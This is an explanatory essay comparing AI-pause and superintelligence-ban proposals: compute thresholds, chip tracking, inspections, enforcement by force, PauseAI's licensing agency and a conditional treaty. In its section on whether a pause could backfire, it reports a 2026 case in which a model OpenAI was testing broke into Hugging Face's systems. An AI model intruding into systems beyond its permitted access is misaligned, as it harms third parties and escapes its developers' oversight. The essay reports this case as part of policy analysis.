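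Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds. They assume that the chips run at half their top speed, using 8-bit numbers.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
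| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The cut-off of 16 makes sense because someone with an undeclared cluster just below it would need about two years to reach the prohibited threshold. The last column doesn't quite fit the draft's deadline, though. Members must gather every covered cluster within 120 days, but the team expects the search for the smallest ones to take two years.

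Scher and colleagues argue that even a state determined to cheat would find it very hard to hide the biggest data centers. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. They think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. Inspectors could also visit other sites that use a lot of power, such as aluminum smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centers. To find smaller clusters, investigators would have to rely on sales records, interviews, informants and undercover purchases.

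New chips should be easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Under both drafts, inspectors would track chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Taiwan might not be able to join as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

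Inspectors would then have to check how the declared chips were being used. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could allow only slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor civilian nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues think that chips secure enough to monitor from a distance are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't determine.

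Members could therefore plausibly detect a huge secret training program, but smaller ones would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A government that gathered 10,000 of these in one place could exceed the treaty's training limit in a little over a day. The drafters don't claim that verification would catch everything, and they say its success is hard to predict.

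Challenge inspections are supposed to fill some of the gaps. Once the council approved one, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours, though no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The country would also have a say in who the inspectors were. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence services, which would receive everything the coalition learned, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. A veto would no doubt look suspicious, but the other founder would have to decide what to do on suspicion alone. Under the book treaty, no state could block an inspection by itself.

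### Limits on research

Even perfect control of chips would not hold AI's abilities in place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the forbidden line of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today:

10^24 × 3^4 ≈ 8 × 10^25

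Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. To keep the halt effective without restricting research, governments would have to lower the thresholds year after year, until they were trying to monitor ordinary people's computers.

Both drafts therefore restrict research, but the book treaty goes further. It covers any improvement in how frontier models are made that would increase their abilities or make AI more efficient to develop or use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrowed this to research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and they explicitly permit work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modeling. Both drafts restrict the design of better AI chips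 and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. The agency would decide which restricted research could continue under supervision and which was forbidden. Members could not allow anyone even to teach or publish the forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt can't last without restrictions on research, though they agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They also think the restrictions would be easier to enforce than they sound, because the leading AI companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in certain organizations. Under the book treaty, governments might also track the researchers' whereabouts. The drafters' main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946,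 which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government.

The reply shows that a long halt needs some limit on research, but not that officials could draw the limit narrowly. A better way of training a medical model might work equally well on a chatbot, so somebody in the agency would have to judge whether the advance was general. The nuclear precedent also doesn't settle whether such secrecy is lawful in the United States, because the government dropped a 1979 court case that might have tested it against the constitutional right to free speech. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting much attention.

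### Changing the thresholds

Because algorithms would probably still improve somewhat, the agency would test the models that members were allowed to train and adjust the limits based on the results. In an urgent case, the director-general could immediately change a FLOP threshold, the size of a covered cluster or the boundary of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

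Under the MIRI agreement, approval requires the consent of both founders, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues present this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it would work equally well to keep a threshold that had become too high. If a new algorithm made runs of 10^23 FLOP dangerous, the director-general could lower the threshold at once, but either country could let it rise again a month later by withholding consent.

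The book treaty has the opposite weakness, because six votes could be enough to raise the limit on training for the whole world. After the agency proposed a change, a majority of the council members present and voting could adopt it, and ten of the 15 members make a quorum. The ban on superintelligence would remain, because nobody can amend the treaty over a member's objection, but it would mean little if the council could steadily raise the FLOP limit that serves as its proxy.

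### A run outside the agreement

Suppose a country that never joined the treaty has collected 10,000 H100s and starts a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. At the speeds in the table above, the run exceeds the treaty's limit after about 28 hours and finishes in less than six days.

Under either draft, members would have tried to prevent this much earlier by refusing to sell the country chips or the equipment to make them. A cluster of this size is close to the smallest that intelligence services could probably locate. If they did find it, the council could ask for information, but the country could refuse and continue the run, because the rule about opening a site within 24 hours would not bind a state that had never accepted it.

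Members would next consider what both drafts call "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing the chips and military strikes on the data center. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first, but members may skip these steps in an emergency or when time is short. Time is short in this case because no sanction works within six days. Once the run was over, somebody could copy the weights elsewhere, and destroying the data center would no longer destroy the model. The gradual steps could only work if governments began them while the country was still collecting chips.

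Under both drafts, any single member with credible evidence could attack without a council vote, provided that the attack was necessary and proportionate. That member would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

Under both drafts, the council would review the attack. The MIRI agreement requires consensus, so if the United States had carried out the attack, it could block any finding against itself. Under the book treaty, a majority of the 15 members could condemn the attack, so a powerful country couldn't block the verdict, though it might ignore it. The council would report to the conference of all member states.

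It isn't clear that an airstrike would be proportionate here. The run would produce a model similar to one anyone can already download, and the MIRI team set the line below the level it expected to be dangerous. But both drafts presume that an unauthorized run above the line is an attempt to build superintelligence, and almost any response to that threat would seem proportionate. The presumption makes the rule easy to apply, but it also lets a state justify an attack without showing that the model was dangerous.

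### Would enforcement risk war?

People raised this objection as soon as Yudkowsky's article appeared. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, was alarmed that he wanted governments to commit in advance to striking other countries, including nuclear powers. The reader saw this as an example of the crude cost-benefit reasoning that the effective altruism community claimed to reject.

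Scher and colleagues reply that force should be a last resort, and that a clear threat makes it less likely to be needed. They add that states already act this way without a treaty. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to wreck Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Setting out the conditions in advance might at least restrain such attacks. Both drafts also cite the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed how far it permits a state to strike first, even though a missile on a launch pad is much closer to an armed attack than a training run is.

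The precedents also all involve strong countries attacking weaker ones without nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If Russia or one of the founders began a forbidden training run, an airstrike on its data centers could start the war that the critics fear. The threat of force is credible mainly against countries that are unlikely to build superintelligence first.

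Either draft also lets any member, including a founder, withdraw after 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and it remains open to attack afterward if it tries to build superintelligence. It is hard to imagine anyone enforcing these terms against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country disable the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses, but they don't require members to adopt them. Without such measures, the halt would last only as long as both founders believed that building superintelligence would be a disaster for themselves too. The plan therefore depends on Scher and colleagues being right that leaders who understood the danger would believe this.

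### How the halt could end

Both drafts are of unlimited duration, and neither has an article stating what would end the halt. Scher and colleagues discuss the matter separately and suggest some possible conditions:

- Researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a record of success over several years.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
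- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- The world has set up a single, internationally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The team expects all this to take a long time, possibly decades. It accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doesn't want to depend on the problem being that easy.

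These conditions are more specific than the confidence that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, but they still leave open how many years of success would be enough and whose agreement would amount to a consensus. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would decide in practice, since only they could raise the thresholds or amend the text. They could do so before researchers were satisfied, or refuse long afterward. Scher and colleagues also foresee a worse situation, in which leaders suspect that a secret project is about to succeed and have to choose between trusting the halt and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

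In *Taking Control*, another paper from 2023, Miotti and Wasil instead propose that before a developer could carry out what they call a critical experiment, it would have to present affirmative evidence that it kept the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. The burden of proof would be on the developer, so failing to find a danger would not be enough. Experiments could be judged one at a time, without the world having to decide all at once that superintelligence had become safe. But if, as the MIRI team believes, nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence, the requirement would work as a ban until somebody did.

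### The civil society call of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, more than 60 civil society organizations and experts called for a global moratorium with quite different conditions (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The full statement appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories work on subjects such as digital rights, labor and the environment. They mention the possible threat to human existence but give more space to harms they say are already occurring, including fraud, surveillance, job losses and the concentration of wealth. In 2023, critics at DAIR treated concern about future AI as a distraction from such harms, but these signatories cite both as reasons for a moratorium.

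The signatories want governments to impose the moratorium immediately and begin negotiating a binding international agreement. They ask AI companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models, and investors to pause their financing. The MIRI drafts would leave existing models in use, but this broader stop would presumably take some current products off the market. It is unclear which ones, because the signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm, and they give no FLOP threshold or other measure that a company could use to check whether its model was included.

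The moratorium would last until five conditions were met. Independent assessors would have to certify advanced models before release, against international standards for safety and human rights, and check that there were effective ways to contain a model and shut it down. Companies would have to disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests. They would also have a duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for the companies and their executives. Governments would have to prohibit systems that nobody can reliably control, including systems whose recursive self-improvement could outrun containment. The last condition would be strict control of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

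Legislatures can create most of these, whereas the MIRI team's conditions depend heavily on scientific results that may never come. Governments with the will to act could therefore satisfy the civil society groups much sooner, perhaps within a few years. Training could then resume before anyone had solved the problem that worries Yudkowsky, with the certifiers and the ban on uncontrollable systems as the remaining protection. The certifiers would examine only finished models, so someone else would have to stop developers from training uncontrollable ones. The signatories don't say who would do this or how they would recognize such a model in advance. They also don't say who would declare that the five conditions had been met. If each government decided for itself, the first to declare success could let its companies resume while the others were still waiting.

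## What would an international agency have to approve under PauseAI's plan?

PauseAI, a campaign group started in 2023, wants a single international agency to approve both training runs and the deployment of finished models. The civil society groups that called for a moratorium in September 2026 did not specify who would decide whether a company may train a model.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI on the chat platform Discord. By 2026 it had a small paid staff, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and a presence in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000 since it began, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes, now the chief executive, and da Rui leave most policy drafting to other organizations. They see PauseAI's main job as giving politicians who already agree a reason to act. When PauseAI held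 a conference at the European Parliament in February, member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

Volunteers therefore write to politicians, meet them, and hold protests to show that voters care. Most of the protests are small. About 300 people attended one in London that da Rui and Fournes describe as the largest on AI safety up to then, and PauseAI Deutschland counted about 90 at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on November 1 (*Vor dem Digital-Gipfel*, 2026). In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days of news stories about AI agents hacking companies (Foot, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026). The French group then planned a march through Paris for November 14, from the US embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, 2026).

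### How the proposal has changed

In the October 9 version of its plan, PauseAI (2024) wanted a treaty signed by all UN member states. Taken literally, this would let any of the 193 members block the pause by refusing to sign. In the February 4 version, PauseAI (2025) asked instead for a new, fast way of making treaties that no single country could veto. It called US and Chinese involvement crucial but still wanted "buy-in from all countries". Both versions have since been replaced by the April 5 version, in which PauseAI (2026) named the agency the AI Safety Agency and gave coalitions of countries a veto over some deployments. The 2024 version still matters because researchers quote its definition of "more powerful than GPT-4".

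A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so removing the veto doesn't bring in a country that refuses to join. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a more workable sequence, in which a few countries start a treaty and others join later, and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It also describes a route without a treaty, in which PauseAI would lobby Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the governments with leverage over them. Training depends on chips from these companies' supply chain, so a pause by any one of the three would stop the whole industry. This might be quicker, but it would leave the decision with one company's board or one government, which fits badly with PauseAI's demand for democratic control.

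### What the agency would approve

PauseAI models its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA mostly inspects and verifies, while national regulators decide whether a nuclear plant may open. PauseAI's agency would have much more power, because it would approve or refuse individual AI projects in every member country.

The agency would have to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, and PauseAI gives one billion parameters (roughly, weights) as an example. A model that size can run on a phone. Training one on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, an amount that the two halt treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unrestricted. If the agency kept to this figure, it would spend much of its time on applications from universities and start-ups.

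Larger runs would face a much stricter test, because the agency could approve them only if their safety "can be guaranteed". In the 2024 version, this applied to any general model more powerful than GPT-4, which meant a model that met at least one of these conditions:

- more than 10^12 parameters
- more than 10^25 FLOP used in training
- capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's

The limits on parameters and training compute overlap. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on only 1.7 trillion tokens, and developers usually train on far more text than that. But many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion at a time can train on about 33 trillion tokens before it reaches the FLOP limit, so the parameter limit matters more for such models.

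Under the plan's limit of 10^25 FLOP, a repeat of GPT-4's own training run would probably have counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-4 took about 70 times the computation of GPT-3, which used roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That makes about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the limit. The limit is still higher than those in several other treaty proposals collected in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which ranged from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP, but only to decide which models carry extra duties.

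PauseAI added the condition about capabilities to catch smaller models that better algorithms had made dangerous. In 2025 it replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86 percent. A score is easier to argue about than whether a model is "more powerful", but somebody still has to predict it before the model exists, and the developer's own staff are best placed to do that. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that a cap on capabilities is tricky to enforce for this reason.

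PauseAI doesn't want to restrict narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images. It avoids defining "narrow" because companies would have a strong incentive to stretch the definition, and relies on the three conditions instead. Because two of those conditions measure only size, the agency would still have to decide how to treat a very large model that only predicts the weather.

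A company with a finished model would then need a second approval before deploying it. Independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities, and the agency could allow deployment only if they found none. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of candidate capabilities that includes cyberattacks, deception, manipulation and acquiring weapons. Finding one would block deployment even if the company had safeguards or careful customers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with strong hacking abilities, would have failed, so Anthropic could not have given it even to its cybersecurity partners. PauseAI also warns against relying entirely on such tests, so a clean result would presumably not be enough.

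### What would "safe" and "democratic" require?

PauseAI wants the pause to last until people know how to build these systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

PauseAI's standard for safety varies. Its proposal requires a guarantee of safety. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, PauseAI writes that development should resume once there is a "good enough consensus" on how to make AI of any power pursue the goals people intend, and also that it should resume once provably safe AI becomes possible. The word "guarantee" could mean either. A survey of experts could establish a consensus, but a proof would need a precise mathematical definition of safety for a system that can do almost anything, and nobody has one. Testing can't provide a guarantee at present. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Safety Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify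 a system as safe.

PauseAI acknowledges that this condition may never be met. It writes that the problem of aligning AI with human goals may be unsolvable, and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". A pause that ends only if researchers solve a possibly unsolvable problem is closer to a prohibition, though PauseAI has called its pause temporary since February 2025.

In practice, PauseAI is proposing a licensing system in which the agency would at first refuse almost every training run. Because the agency would judge one run at a time, the pause might not end on any particular day. The agency could approve a somewhat larger model once it was satisfied about that model, while still refusing the rest.

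Democratic control is a separate demand that would apply even to a system everyone agreed was safe. In earlier versions of its plan, PauseAI explained this demand only by saying that a superintelligence is too powerful for a single company or country to control. By April 2026, it had added a way for a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" to veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system and to object to details such as its instructions or the values its developers had given it.

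This would protect small countries better than the halt treaty that gives the United States and China a veto each. But it is democracy among governments, many of them unelected. Much also depends on how large the blocking coalition must be and how it is counted. If a third of UN members were enough, with one vote each, the 65 smallest could block a deployment while representing about one percent of the world's people. If the threshold were a third of the world's population instead, India and China together could block one.

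The phrase could also be given other meanings. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would give ordinary people a more direct say than a vote of states would, though a government that disliked the result would have less reason to obey it. Under either arrangement, people who think safety is a matter for engineers would have to accept that a political body could refuse a system the engineers had approved.

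### Should one country pause first?

In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its plan, PauseAI wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States, or even California alone. It then wrote that nobody could expect countries or companies to give up their competitive advantage for long if others did not pause too.

The two statements are compatible if the national pause is short. A country with a clear lead could stop for a few months, lose little, and use the time to get others to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, which gives a rough idea of how long such a pause could last. But PauseAI doesn't describe such a plan or say what the leading country should do if nobody followed. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, it gives a national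 pause that lets worse actors get ahead as an example of a result that might be worse than no pause.

Its leaders have since settled on a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes describe their demand as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause", partly because they fear that people will otherwise hear a proposal for the West to stop and China to win. The Berlin protesters accordingly asked Germany to start negotiations with other EU states and Britain rather than pause on its own. Reports don't always convey this position accurately. Foot reported that the British campaign wanted the government to force companies not to develop the next generation of AI, whereas *One year of PauseAI UK* gives the campaign's main goal as a global pause regulated by an international agency.

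### A treaty that lets development continue

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argued in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* that many people see an immediate global pause like PauseAI's as politically unpalatable, because AI that matches people across most tasks may still be a long way off and today's systems can do much good. It proposed that states agree now on what would trigger a pause, and let development continue until that happens.

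Scholefield and colleagues proposed a more detailed version in 2025. States would agree to closely supervise development above a compute threshold, and would delegate this to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries set up from 2023 onward to test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would also test models at intervals during development, with enough access to examine their inner workings. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure that its development paused.

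Private auditors would separately check each developer's security, its procedures for managing risk, and whether its staff took safety seriously. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computation those customers used. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and would need both the United States and China to join. Unlike some other proposals, it would not exempt an international research laboratory.

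PauseAI's plan requires the developer to show that a model will be safe before training it, while the conditional treaty allows training unless the institutes find the risk unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the treaty as a proposal for a pause when the institutes determine that AI's risks have become unacceptable.

The provisions are less clear about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would put the burden back on the developer. But their next sentence requires a pause if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk. The institutes may also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risks stay below a set level. As a precedent, Scholefield and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator's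 target of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If an institute required a comparable figure for AI, its role would be very similar to that of PauseAI's agency.

The wording matters when an institute is neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it isn't, which will often be the case with present testing methods. If the institutes are sure a model is safe, it continues under both readings, and if they are sure it is dangerous, it stops.

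### One model under both plans

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 400 billion weights, of which 40 billion are used on each token, on 30 trillion tokens. The run takes:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is under both of PauseAI's size limits. But the company's engineers expect the model to score 90 percent on MMLU, so the capability condition in the 2025 version applies, and the agency can approve the model only with a guarantee of safety. The company can offer only its record with smaller models, its plans for testing, and its opinion that nothing alarming will happen. The agency refuses, so the model is never built.

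If the engineers had predicted 85 percent, the run would have needed only the ordinary approval for models above a billion parameters. The company therefore has a reason to keep its forecast low. If the finished model then scored 90 percent, the agency could still refuse to let anyone deploy it, but the weights would already exist and would have to be guarded.

Under the conditional treaty, the result depends first on the threshold, for which Scholefield and colleagues give no number. If the institutes chose 10^25 FLOP and used no other measure, they would not supervise this model. Suppose instead that they chose 10^24 and the company starts training under their supervision. Partway through, testers find that the model answers difficult questions about dangerous viruses.

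Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's explanation of why this doesn't settle much. A model that can't answer such questions is probably not dangerous in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon, since that takes more than answers. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomized trial in which some people without expertise get the model's help and others don't. He assumes that governments will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, who would put the burden of proof on developers instead, acknowledge that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

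A trial like Righetti's could take months. Training continues during the trial if the institutes need only find out whether the risk is unacceptable, but stops if they must first be convinced that it is acceptable. The company and its government will presumably prefer the first reading.

The institutes also might not be neutral. A country's own institute may be the only one with clearance to examine the inner workings of models developed there, so other countries would have to accept its results. An American institute would then judge American companies, and the American government would have to enforce its decision. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

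If the trial showed that the model was dangerous, the conditional treaty would stop its development only after the company had saved working copies. PauseAI's plan avoids this by refusing the training run, but it would also block many harmless models. The conditional treaty makes more sense if warning signs appear well before a model can do serious damage, and if governments act on them. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that even a coordinated slowdown triggered by agreed risk thresholds assumes that states will restrain a technology they increasingly associate with survival and military advantage. A government might therefore be unwilling to stop developing a model that was capable enough to trigger the pause.

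### Could a pause backfire?

Some people who take the risks seriously think pausing would make them worse. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, which became one of the main texts in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. PauseAI has replied to her and to several related objections.

Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt the way engineers improve most things, which is to build something, see how it misbehaves, correct it and try again. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well. She didn't count jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to say something harmful, as evidence against this, because even the best people can be manipulated. She regarded resistance to manipulation as separate from having good aims.

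PauseAI answers that its agency could approve some larger runs for researchers to learn from, provided that somebody could first assure their safety. This answer is of limited help, because the research is meant to find out how to assure safety. If no assurance is possible, PauseAI suggests that people might use other technologies to increase their own intelligence, but that suggestion falls far short of a research program.

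Events since 2023 support both sides. Researchers have found failures in stronger models that they could not have studied in GPT-4. But in the summer of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. OpenAI learned something from a failure that harmed another company. Learning by trial and error also requires that people survive each error, and Yudkowsky denies that they would if the AI were much smarter than they are. A pause starting now would at least leave researchers with much better models to study than Belrose had in mind, if existing models stayed available.

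A different worry is that chips would keep improving while nobody was allowed to use them for larger models. Belrose pointed out that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause of t years, the same money would buy more computation by a factor of:

2^(t/2.5)

This comes to 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. If the pause ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately, and AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to react. People call this a hardware overhang.

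The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause, and after six months the factor is only about 1.15. Even a factor of 16 equals less than two years of growth in the computation used for frontier training runs, which Epoch AI estimates increases fivefold a year. Better algorithms could matter more. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, ten years would yield a factor of about 59,000, though research might well slow if nobody could test ideas on large models.

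PauseAI thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, but it takes the possibility seriously enough to support pausing relevant improvements to hardware and algorithms too. It admits that software is harder to control than hardware, because chips are easier to trace. It would consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and even advances in chip design, since it expects that someone could otherwise one day train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. It also argues that nobody should end the pause before AI is safe, however good chips have become. Approving training runs one by one would also help with an overhang, because the agency could raise the permitted size in steps.

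The remaining objection is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would not. PauseAI agrees that this would happen under a national pause, so it wants a treaty enforced by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, perhaps military force. It expects that tracking chip sales would reveal at least some secret projects, and that non-state groups could not secretly gather enough chips until at least a decade after the big companies had become able to build human-level AI. It also relies on US, Dutch and Taiwanese control of the chip supply, but a large country that already has chips, or is learning to make its own, has less to fear from losing that supply.

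Even a pause that everyone obeyed could change which companies were in the lead. PauseAI notes that people worried about AI founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that a long pause would give less worried competitors time to catch up. It argues that this would matter only if the pause ended on a fixed date. Under its plan, nobody could resume without showing that their AI was safe, so it would not matter much who was in the lead.

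That answer works only as long as the condition holds. A stop that may last decades has to survive many elections and changes of government, and if even one government abandoned the condition early, the improved chips and the new competitors would matter again. *Is pausing AI possible?* argues for running this risk anyway because there may not be enough time to solve alignment without a pause.

Others fear instead that the pause would never end. PauseAI cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who worries that fear could one day make all AI development taboo. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, thinks there is a low chance that development would not restart for an extremely long time. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) compares the worry to that of a burning person who won't let anyone put out the fire for fear of never being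 warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. Her argument is persuasive about forgetting but less persuasive about PauseAI's plan, under which people might remember what they were missing and still be unable to give the required guarantee or win over the coalition that holds a veto.

PauseAI doesn't expect governments to adopt its plan as written. It writes that lobbying has only "vaguely directional effects" and that a badly enforced international pause could be worse than none. Most of its replies assume the full plan, with a treaty that includes the main powers, an agency with real authority, and a condition that nobody relaxes. A legislature that liked the idea might enact only the national part, because it controls only that part. PauseAI's remedy is to be consistent and clear about what it wants, which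 may influence a legislature but can't stop it from passing only part of the plan.

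## When could a ban on superintelligence be lifted, and who would say so?

PauseAI's plan has an agency, size limits and a veto for coalitions of countries, while the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on October 22, 2025, is one sentence long. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* also lists Prince Harry as a signatory. Five months after the statement was published, a US senator quoted it in a bill, and by September 2026 he had written another bill that would make superintelligence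 a crime.

### What the statement asks for

Unlike a six-month pause, the prohibition would not end automatically. The words "not lifted before" only set a minimum, so even if scientists agreed and the public approved, somebody would still have to decide to lift it. The signatories don't say who would decide, or who would judge whether there is a consensus or enough public support. They also don't address their demand to anyone, though in practice only governments can prohibit a technology.

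This vagueness was probably deliberate. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the statement's preamble, which gives its aim as creating common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. For that purpose, signatures matter more than procedures. People who agree on a prohibition might well disagree about whether the United Nations, the US Congress or a panel of scientists should end it, so each added detail would have lost some signatories.

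Stuart Russell, the textbook author who also signed the 2023 letter, said the statement was a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction, and not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. His reading has some merit, since people don't usually describe a new drug as banned merely because its maker hasn't yet shown that it works.

But a drug company can send its evidence to a regulator, which must answer. The statement gives a developer with excellent evidence about superintelligence nowhere to send it and no right to a decision. Public buy-in is also not a safety measure. If every scientist were satisfied but most people still didn't want superintelligence, the prohibition would remain and would then be a ban in the ordinary sense. Russell's reading therefore fits the condition about scientists much better than the one about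 the public.

### What would count as scientific consensus?

The statement requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is a stronger claim than that it could be. A researcher might think a sound method exists but doubt that a company in a race would take the time to use it. Scientists would therefore have to agree about companies, regulators and rival governments as well as technology, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how these institutions behave. It would make more sense to ask them about a specific plan, in which a named developer would use a known method under supervision. The statement doesn't require such a plan, but it is hard to see how scientists could agree without one.

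One way to establish a consensus is to follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which researchers assess the published evidence and governments then approve a summary line by line. The closest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, describes where researchers disagree but doesn't recommend policies or rule on whether anyone may build a model. Governments could ask a similar panel of experts to make that ruling, but they would have to choose its members. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build the next one. Academics are more independent, but often can't examine the most capable models.

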